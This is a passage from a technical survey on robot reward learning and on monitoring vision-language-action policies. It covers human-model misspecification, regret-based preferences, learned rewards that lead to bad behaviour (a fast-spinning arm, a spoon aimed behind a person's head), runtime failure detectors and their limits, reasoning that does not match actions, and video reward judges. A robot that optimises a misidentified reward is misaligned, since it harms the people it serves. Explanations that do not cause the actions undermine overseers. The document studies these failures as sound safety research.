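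In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the harm a person's bias does to a robot's inference with the harm done by not knowing about the bias. One of their simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, and so headed for a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot using the Boltzmann model concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one. Across their tests, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model reduced accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. When the robot knew about a bias, the bias sometimes even improved its inference, because a predictable error still reveals what the person was aiming for.

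People may also be mistaken about the robot. If an arm responds to its joystick half a second late, someone who doesn't know about the delay may start turning too late and hit a laptop. A robot that assumes they knew will conclude that they accepted the risk. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports a similar mistake in a lunar landing game played by ten people. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that inferred the landing site from those flights and assumed the pilots were skilled would tend to place the site too close to the middle.

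Awkward controls cause similar errors on physical robots. In the ROVE experiments, for example, the humanoid copied its operators' hesitation. Bıyık argues that penalising every intervention equally also discards information about how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. His group has tried choice models from behavioural economics that include known human biases, but a designer has to know which bias to include, and it may differ between users.

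### Judging decisions instead of totals

The usual model of comparisons, including the one in Christiano and colleagues' method, also assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

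Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second until the coffee arrives. Two clips each last two seconds and start six seconds from the person, so V(start) is −6. In the first, the arm moves towards the person and ends four seconds away. In the second, it moves in the wrong direction and ends eight seconds away.

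| Clip | Total reward | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the person | −2 | −4 | −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 |
| Away from the person | −2 | −8 | −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 |

The two clips have the same total reward, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

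Knox and colleagues prove that a robot using the regret model can find a reward with the same best behaviours as the true one, given unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. With people who judge by total reward, this isn't guaranteed in several cases, including when each clip contains only one step. They also collected human preferences in a grid world, where regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did and tended to produce better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes total reward as the most common model and as simpler to use. Calculating regret requires the robot to work out the best behaviour for every reward it considers.

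*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by total reward, the robot learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action available, and treats that as the reward. This can still lead to good behaviour in the original setting, since the best actions score highest. But advantage depends on the surroundings. Moving left may have been the best action only because the person was sitting on the left, and a robot that learned "moving left is good" would be wrong once they changed seats.

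The regret model is also imperfect, because it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar robot. The models make identical predictions when the results of actions are certain and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. Comparing complete deliveries from the same starting position, instead of short excerpts, therefore avoids much of the problem of choosing between them.

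### How much accuracy a model of people needs

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues give both a discouraging and an encouraging answer.

In any task with continuous actions, such as moving an arm, a small error in the robot's model of people can lead it to badly misread someone's preferences. For any set of demonstrations and any allowed error in the model, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that error but for whom the robot infers the wrong reward weights. The squared error in those weights is more than half the largest possible between any two sets of weights.

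The proof depends on a very unusual person. In the paper's illustration, this person behaves exactly as the robot expects unless they hold one extreme preference. If they do, they are a billion times more likely to choose actions within a tiny range that includes the recorded action. The range can be so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action is strong evidence of the extreme preference, and the robot misses it.

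The encouraging result excludes such people by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with preferences. Roughly, if raising a reward weight makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The KL divergence measures the model's error and is zero when the predicted and actual choices have the same probabilities. The constant c describes how sharply the person's choices distinguish one set of weights from another. Halving the model's error halves this limit.

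Hong and colleagues tested this relationship with simulated biases in grid worlds and the lunar landing game, and with a model of the ten human players. Small errors in the model never produced large errors in the reward. The discouraging result therefore seems a poor guide to ordinary human mistakes. However, each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a household robot has to infer many. The theory also assumes that the demonstrations contain enough information to identify the reward. In the earlier example, no demonstration took place near a phone, so the robot can't infer the phone's weight in the reward from the person's choices. In that case c is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Hong and colleagues warn against relying on the limit when its conditions may not hold.

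### Rewards that predict choices but produce bad behaviour

A robot can learn the wrong reward even when its model of the person is accurate. The causal confusion that can arise when a robot copies demonstrations, as with the lamp beside the laptop, also occurs in reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion".

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward misidentification in three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward compared 52,326 pairs of runs for each task. The researchers trained a reward network on these comparisons and tested it on pairs left out of training. They then trained one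 policy to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the failures weren't due to poor optimisation. In the reaching task, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one. The bad policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Faster runs had been slightly better on average in the training data, and no run had been fast enough to show the speed at which this stopped being true.

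In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon toward the back of the head, which brings it closer to the mouth only until the spoon reaches it. The highest-scoring position was therefore behind the person's head. A robot carrying coffee could make the same mistake. If the laptop was always to the right of the arm in the recordings, "further left" would predict people's choices as well as "further from the laptop", and a robot that learned to go as far left as possible might carry the cup off the desk.

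Tien and colleagues also found that mistakes in the comparisons greatly reduced the policies' performance while the networks' accuracy stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Hiding relevant information was especially damaging. When the network for the feeding task couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so the missing information was needed to learn what the person wanted but not to carry out the task.

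Some remedies worked for particular tasks. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching, but it didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Giving the network an input that showed whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved scratching. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance worse. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which would let people object to the spinning arm once it appeared.

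These experiments show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. They used simulated people and short lists of measurements, so they don't show how often reward models trained on real video fail like this.

### Learning less when nothing explains the feedback

A robot can limit the harm from misreading feedback by checking whether any reward it can represent explains the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by estimating β, which describes how closely the person's behaviour follows the reward, together with the reward weights instead of fixing it in advance. If some set of weights makes the behaviour look sensible, the estimated β is high and the robot learns as usual. If the behaviour looks random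 under every set of weights, β is low and the robot's beliefs hardly change.

This method would help the earlier robot that tracked only path length and misread a person's morning detours. Because the method keeps the overall size of the weights fixed, the robot can fit the detours only by setting β near zero. It then correctly learns that it can't explain this person's behavior.

For pushes, the calculation has to be fast enough to run while the arm moves. The robot compares the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

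β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose a robot knows only about the cup's distance from the table. A person who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down with a strength of 5, when 4.9 would have been enough. Another person twists the cup upright with the same strength, which happens to lower it slightly, and a downward push of strength 1 would have lowered it as much. The estimated β is about 24 times lower for the second person, because the twist was a very inefficient way to lower a cup.

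The robot converts β into a probability p that its features explain the push, using data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the usual weight update by p. If p is 0.1, a change of −0.8 becomes −0.08. In one example, where people tried to keep a cup upright, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and moved erratically. The robot that estimated β largely avoided both problems.

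Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop and the robot had a feature for it, the method identified the right weights with high confidence. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence slightly, because some people demonstrated the task less well than others.

Learning less protects the robot from false conclusions, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted. The researchers suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification, or dismiss a correction it can't explain and continue with its task. Dismissal seems a poor choice for the coffee delivery, since a robot without a laptop feature would ignore the push meant to protect the laptop. When β is low, the robot would do better to ask for clarification, or to request a new feature as Bobu, Wiggert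 and colleagues' later method does.

The check also becomes less useful as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a rich enough set can explain almost any single input, so a missing feature looks like slight clumsiness on the person's part until they have given much more feedback. In an extreme case, Tien and colleagues' networks predicted more than 90% of the comparisons correctly, so testing how well they explained the feedback would not have revealed the spinning arm.

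## Detecting deviations while the robot acts

When a robot misunderstands a person, or understands them but fumbles the grasp, a runtime monitor may still prevent harm if it flags the error in time. Monitors for VLAs mostly look for task failures, so how well they catch deviations from intent depends on how often those deviations are also task failures.

### From signal to response

A monitor repeats the same steps each time the policy chooses new actions:

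1. **Signal.** It reads something that may reveal trouble, such as the camera images, the planned motion or the policy's activations (the numbers inside its network).
2. **Score.** It turns the signal into a single number, which should be higher when failure is more likely.
3. **Threshold.** It compares the score with a limit that the developers set using past runs.
4. **Alarm.** If the score is above the limit, it raises an alarm.
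5. **Response.** The robot stops, retries or hands over to a person.

The right response depends on the fault. Retrying makes sense after a missed grasp but not after a spill. Stopping is not always safe, because a robot that stops halfway through pouring coffee may flood the desk. Handing control to a person works only if someone is available and has time to react, so early alarms are more useful than late ones.

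### What a monitor can watch

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that a failing VLA's activations tend to fall in the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network as a detector to recognise this region, using recorded runs that were each labelled only as a success or a failure. One version gives each step a failure score from 0 to 1 and keeps a running total. It takes less than a millisecond per step.

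Detection and false-alarm rates both depend on the threshold, so Gu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 50%. Across four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE averaged 78% on tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 74% for the best alternative. It also did best on a real Franka arm, tested on 13 tasks with 60 runs each. An average of 78% is useful, but it means that the successful run still scores higher in about 22% of pairs.

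Another signal is disagreement between successive plans. Because VLAs usually predict more actions than they execute, consecutive plans overlap. If one plan moves the cup to the left of the laptop and the next moves it to the right, the policy may be failing. In 2024, Agia and colleagues built a monitor on this idea that sampled up to 256 plans at a time and compared their distributions, while a vision-language model answered questions about the video. Sampling multiple plans is slow with a large VLA. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten plans instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

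Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare just one plan with the next. They divide the mismatch by the length of the arm's planned movement, because a 1 cm mismatch matters more when inserting a plug than when crossing a table. They also average the result over time, since a policy that is working well sometimes changes its plan.

VLA-FAIL combines this with a second score, which measures how unusual the policy's activations are:

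d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the current activations, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in the policy's training data. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data varied little. If the activations followed a normal distribution, a high score would mean that the current ones were very unlikely. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold. It needs no recordings of failures and adds only 1% to 2% to the computing time.

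Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks with two VLAs, over roughly 80 runs for each policy. The area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are right) against recall (the share of failures caught) averaged about 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.77 for π0.5. They argue that only the combination of scores is reliable across tasks, but plan disagreement alone averaged 0.83 for π0.5, higher than the combination. The clearer benefit of combining the scores was faster detection. On a timing score where 0 is best and a missed failure counts as 1, the combination scored 0.18 in simulation with X-VLA, compared with 0.27 for plan disagreement alone, though with π0.5 the score hardly changed.

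The plan disagreement score works well when the robot makes jerky movements, whereas the unusual activation score more often reveals a robot that keeps repeating an action or falls back on a default motion. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction.

A vision-language model monitoring the video could detect an ignored instruction by comparing the scene with the request. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), such a monitor had a balanced accuracy of 71% (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone) and took 2.3 seconds per step. The paper's own detector, which reads activations, reached 84% in a thousandth of a second. The comparison puts the video monitor at a disadvantage, because it used a fairly small model and counted a whole run as failed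 if it judged any one frame to be a failure. But at 2.3 seconds per step, its warning could still come too late to stop the robot from moving the cup over the laptop.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Scores naturally rise and fall during a run. Grasping a cup is harder than moving towards it, so a score that is normal during the grasp may be worrying a second earlier. SAFE therefore uses a time-varying limit, called a conformal band, that it fits to successful runs. A simple version works as follows:

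1. Average the scores of some successful runs at each time t, which gives μₜ.
2. For each of N other successful runs, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds μₜ.
3. As in KnowNo's calibration, sort these N amounts and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μₜ + q.

With 19 runs in the second step and α = 10%, q is the 18th smallest amount. Suppose q is 0.15 and the average score is 0.10 one second into the run and 0.30 at four seconds, during the grasp. The limits are then 0.25 and 0.45, so a score of 0.35 triggers an alarm at one second but not at four.

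If a new run is successful and comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the chance that it triggers any alarm is at most α. This guarantee covers the whole run because the method uses only the largest excess from each earlier run. If it instead allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps were independent, more than 99% of successful 50-step runs would trigger an alarm.

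The guarantee puts no limit on missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The band also assumes that all runs reach the same stage of the task at the same time. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold instead because some of their runs varied greatly in length.

### When the scene or the policy changes

As with KnowNo, the guarantee does not hold if new runs differ from those used for calibration. Clutter or an unfamiliar phrase can raise the scores of runs that are going well, which causes false alarms, or change the scores of failing runs so that the monitor misses them. SAFE's tests on unfamiliar tasks fall outside the guarantee because SAFE calibrated the band on familiar ones. Retraining the policy causes the same problem by changing its activations, so a developer who updates a VLA should at least recalibrate the monitor.

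*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) aims to prepare SAFE for such changes. It adds distracting objects to scenes, rewords instructions, reruns the policy under these conditions, and uses the new runs to train the detector and calibrate its band. The table compares the two methods under changed conditions, which on the real robot included new objects, new tasks and different lighting. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and the last column shows the F1 of a monitor that flags every run.

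| Policy and setting | ROC area: SAFE | ROC area: SAFECAST | F1: SAFE | F1: SAFECAST | F1: flag every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated the ROC areas from a limited range of thresholds, so the areas aren't comparable with the 78% above. SAFECAST improved the area in every setting, and the improvement was statistically significant in all but the OpenVLA one. With π0 on the real robot, however, flagging every run would have given a higher F1 than either method. This strategy gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as they did there, but the result still shows how weak detection can be in an unfamiliar scene.

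The extra runs make the calibration data more like what the robot will meet, as far as the developers can predict it. They don't restore the guarantee, and Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the runs match deployment conditions. Developers can do much of this preparation in simulation. Detectors trained on simulated runs and calibrated on real ones did better than detectors that used only real runs.

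### Finding the moment a failure begins

If a robot carries a cup of coffee well for nine seconds and drops it in the tenth, SAFE labels all ten seconds as failure in its training data. The detector then learns to treat some good behaviour as a sign of failure.

Park and colleagues get around this without asking anyone to mark when each failure began. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, compares a failed run with a successful one using the loss

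max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is a margin. The loss is zero once the worst moment of the failed run scores at least m higher than the worst moment of the successful one, so the ordinary moments of a failed run need not have high scores. A second term finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

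The same work compares several signals on the same runs. The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. The real-robot tests, on an xArm 6, left out plan disagreement because sampling several plans was too slow.

| Signal | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real cubes | π0.5, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | 51% | 63% | 61% | 68% | 63% |
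| Learned likelihood of activations | 55% | 68% | 67% | 66% | 84% |
| Disagreement between sampled plans | 62% | 49% | 59% | – | – |
| SAFE | 78% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 89% | 71% | 91% | 97% |

The methods that learn to classify failures did best in most of these tests, which suggests that recordings of failures are worth collecting. Plan disagreement might have done better with more than the ten samples used here. A monitor with 97% balanced accuracy must catch at least 94% of failures and flag at most 6% of successful runs. At 71%, it could be missing more than half of the failures.

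*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trains a failure detector on rough labels derived from the planned actions, treating unusually small or large movements and disagreement between plans as signs of failure. People then mark when failures begin in up to 15% of the runs, chosen because the detector is least certain about them and labels help most there.

On unfamiliar simulated tasks with π0, FailureSpot achieved an ROC area of 82% for whole runs, compared with 68% for SAFE, and 91% for individual moments, compared with 77%. With OpenVLA it did no better than SAFE, possibly because that model plans one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot raised the alarm before the average time when people judged that the failure had begun. This is promising for early intervention, although some alarms may still have come late, and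 an alarm long before anything goes wrong may be correct only by chance.

For π0, the rough labels alone gave ROC areas of 30% to 35% for whole runs on unfamiliar tasks, worse than guessing. Ma and colleagues observe that π0 often fails by repeating the same grasp attempt. Its plans then agree, so a score based on disagreement would not reveal the failure.

### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If 5% of runs fail, 1,000 runs include 50 failures, of which the monitor catches 45. It also flags about 48 of the 950 good runs, so fewer than half of its alarms are right. The table shows how that fraction changes with the failure rate.

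| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Researchers usually test monitors under conditions closer to the top row. The policies in Park and colleagues' real-robot tests failed in 36% to 39% of runs, and Gu and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures on their real robot. On a robot that rarely fails, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms will be false. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is right. In the middle row, α could be 5%, but only 49% of alarms are right.

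For 90% of alarms to be right at a 5% failure rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only five of the 950 good runs, or about 0.5%. A conformal band with α = 0.5% needs at least 199 successful calibration runs, and the stricter threshold would probably miss more failures. An easier option is to follow each alarm with a slower check, for example by a vision-language model. If that check kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 41 true alarms and 5 false ones would remain. This assumes that the monitor and the slower check make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to fail in the same cluttered scenes.

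### Successful runs that the person would object to

Suppose the developers label a delivery successful whenever the coffee arrives, and half of the successful runs pass over the laptop. Training then teaches a detector like SAFE to give the runs over the laptop low scores. Calibration with α = 5% also guarantees that the monitor flags at most 5% of successful runs on average, so it can flag at most 10% of those that pass over the laptop, even if it flags no others.

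The limit is less strict if such deliveries are rare. If only 2% of successful runs cross the laptop, the guarantee allows a monitor to flag all of them, and one like VLA-FAIL might do so because the route is unusual. But it would flag a harmless unusual route just as readily. These monitors could therefore catch the laptop crossing, even though their training labels don't mark it as a failure.

The tests of SAFE, VLA-FAIL, SAFECAST, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot can't show how often this happens. All five score alarms by whether the robot completes its task or makes progress towards it, so a justified alarm about the laptop would count as false. So would an alarm about Sinha and colleagues' crushed chips, if the robot only had to pick up the bag to succeed.

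If people labeled a delivery as failing from the moment the cup reached the laptop, a detector could learn to warn about it, provided that the VLA's activations contain information about the laptop's position.

A monitor can also check a condition that a person has stated. OopsieRecover does this with rules it derives from corrections that people have explained. Its perfect record in the steam-handle test is encouraging, but the researchers deliberately led the robot into a problem each time, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms in ordinary use.

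Other conditions depend on what objects are for. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They call these semantic hazards and note that they are rarely apparent from the objects' positions. The harm may also come long after the mistake, so a monitor that responds only to visible trouble would be too late. They see language and vision-language models as a way to check proposed actions in advance, but warn that a monitor for a general-purpose robot needs an equally broad understanding of safety. They report no measurements of how well such checks work.

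### Checking motion against the robot's plan

Some VLAs generate a written plan before they act, which a monitor can compare with the motion. SEAL, the method in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses this comparison to choose between possible motions. It samples ten sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to check whether that outcome matches the robot's current step, such as "pick up the soup". The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

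SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of simulated runs on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the camera position and background, success fell to 45%, still the best of the four methods they compared. They predicted outcomes with copies of the simulator, so the predictions were far better than a real robot could make. To save time, SEAL gives the vision-language model only an image from the start of the run and the predicted final image. Like the pictures in π0.7's prompt, these don't show the route the cup took.

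A plan itself may also be wrong. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called TRUST to predict, before a VLA finishes writing its reasoning, whether that reasoning will be correct. For DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, TRUST caught 84% of incorrect reasoning and wrongly flagged 13% of correct reasoning, with another AI model judging which reasoning was correct. Using TRUST to steer the VLA's reasoning raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69% to 90%.

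Steering did not improve the arm's performance. Over 1,509 simulated runs, task success was 78.9% without steering and 78.3% with it, seemingly because DeepThinkVLA's actions don't reliably match its written reasoning. When the reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may not be errors, since a gripper that is already holding a cup doesn't need to close again, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. In a further test of 100 runs, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish in its place and 91% with no reasoning at all. None of these differences was statistically significant.

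A person supervising this robot would learn little by reading its plans, but that isn't true of every model. When Karnik and colleagues applied TRUST to a driving model, collisions in difficult scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, and the car slowed down more after its reasoning called for braking. Developers therefore need to measure how closely a policy's actions follow its reasoning before they use that reasoning to monitor it.

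A robot's motion can consistently match its plan even if the plan didn't cause it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model can choose its action in some other way and produce a matching explanation. They propose testing for this by changing the circumstances that the explanation cites. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane once an editing tool has removed the tree from the image. Removing the laptop would test the coffee robot in the same way. If the robot still takes the detour, its statement about protecting the laptop did not explain its route.

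## Judging behaviour after the run

After a run, a judge can watch the whole recording and take more time than a runtime monitor, which has to decide while the robot is still moving. Developers use these judgements to compare policies, select training data and reward the robot in reinforcement learning, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the next version of the robot behaves.

### What a success label hides

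The simplest way to judge a run is to label it a success or a failure, either by having a person watch it or by having a classifier check the camera images. This label leaves out mistakes made during a successful run. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released recordings of 3,156 runs in which a robot handled parcels and scanned medicine bottles. All the runs ended in success and would get the same label, but in 263 of them the robot made a mistake on the way, such as dropping an object or closing its gripper on nothing. Mistakes occurred in 179 of the 244 runs where a policy acted alone until a person stepped in to correct it.

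Freeform Preference Learning avoids this loss of detail by scoring several aspects of a run separately. Most automatic judges give one score for progress, which distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure but measures only how much of the task is done.

### Scoring any task from video

A general-purpose reward model scores a video against an instruction without having been trained on that task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 1, where nothing relevant to the goal has changed, to 5, where the final state meets every requirement. They chose a progress scale because policies in simulation learned faster from predicted progress than from predicted success.

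Most robot datasets contain few failures for such a model to learn from, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful recordings. They either changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or cut the video short. When they trained their smaller model without these examples, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

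The test, released in January 2026, compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose scores people had checked. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average distance from the correct score) for five of the models. The last column covers only the runs from RoboArena, a collection in which real policies succeeded and failed naturally.

| Model | All examples | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
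| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

All five did worse on the natural runs. The averages also hide large differences between datasets, with GPT-5's error ranging from about 0.3 to 1.4.

The rewards were good enough to train a real arm, though human rewards worked better. In 20 trials per policy, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with rewards from RoboReward 8B, to 10% with those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and to 75% with human rewards. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward, 45% with Gemini and 90% with human rewards.

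General-purpose models often treat a robot's behaviour as if it had followed the instruction. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded changes between successive images, so any movement would have scored well. To avoid this, they use separate model calls. One call describes the video without access to the instruction, but with a list of objects so that it doesn't leave out important ones. Another uses the description and the instruction to write a description of success, then scores each moment against it.

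With GPT-6 Astra, this method beat RoboReward on RoboReward's own benchmark without any robot-specific training, so the January ranking is out of date. Developers can also include a condition such as "the cup never passes over the laptop" in the written criterion. But the method typically uses only eight images per run. In a ten-second delivery, those images are about 1.4 seconds apart, so they could miss a quick pass over the laptop. *SOLE-R1* (2026) lists missed brief events among the recurring errors of the reward models it examined.

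### Learning to measure progress

For a successful demonstration, a simple progress label is the fraction of time that has passed, t/T. A failed run has no such label, because its progress may rise and fall. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, therefore train one network on three objectives at once:

loss = progress loss + success loss + comparison loss.

The first two train the network to score each frame of a video. The third trains it to pick which of two videos better follows the instruction, so a failed run can be useful for training even if nobody knows how far it got. The pairs come from good and bad attempts at the same task, from runs of different tasks, and from successful videos with a section played backwards to imitate lost progress.

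Liang and colleagues measured how well Robometer's final scores ranked runs in unfamiliar settings, using the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.31 when trained only on progress and success, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed runs. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47. When Robometer was used to train a policy on a real arm, success rose from 20% to 85%. Success reached 55% with RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

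Time is a poor measure of progress when a demonstrator fumbles. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, instead divide a task into K stages and give each a share of the total progress in proportion to

w = K × (length of the stage) / T, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25.

Suppose a demonstrator takes 12 seconds and several attempts to grasp a cup, 4 seconds to carry it and 4 seconds to set it down. Labels based on time put progress at 60% when the arm has the cup. ProcVLM weights the three stages 1.25, 0.75 and 0.75, which puts progress at 1.25/2.75, or 45%. Within a stage, progress grows with how much the image changes, so a pause adds almost nothing. But failed grasps also change the image, so they still count as some progress. When judging a new run, ProcVLM first lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress.

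ProcVLM adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks. One successful example of each task raised its success-detection score from 0.67 to 0.79, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Robometer's score stayed at about 0.44. Feng and colleagues also used ProcVLM to label good and bad actions for a real robot stacking bowls, much as RECAP does with its value function. After 10,000 training steps, the robot's success score was 83.3%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary imitation.

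### When progress is lost

In Wang and colleagues' recordings, released in October 2026, people marked where each error began and ended, which allows a more direct test of how judges respond to mistakes. The correct progress score falls during an error, no faster than it rose before the error, and rises again as the robot recovers. The rate of decline is a convention, since nobody can measure how much progress a dropped bottle undoes.

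Their own model, REMORA, stores information from earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. If several levels seem likely, it selects the one nearest its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this rule gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, against 6.0 when taking the median. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and was slightly better at putting moments in the right order. REMORA's advantage was clearer on parcels, with an error of 1.1 points against 1.8, but only one of the 196 parcel runs in the test contained a mistake. The benchmark also contains no run in which the robot failed to recover.

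In November, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test of 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, including failed runs. The table shows how five of the judges handled moments when progress fell.

| Judge | Falls it detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 70% |
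| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| ProcVLM | 47% | 13% |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% |

The two general-purpose models, which were given each video's frames in order, missed about three-quarters of the falls. The specialised models mostly raised false alarms or, in RoboReward's case, hardly responded. The general-purpose models were better at detecting a dropped object than a misplaced one, presumably because a careful placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction.

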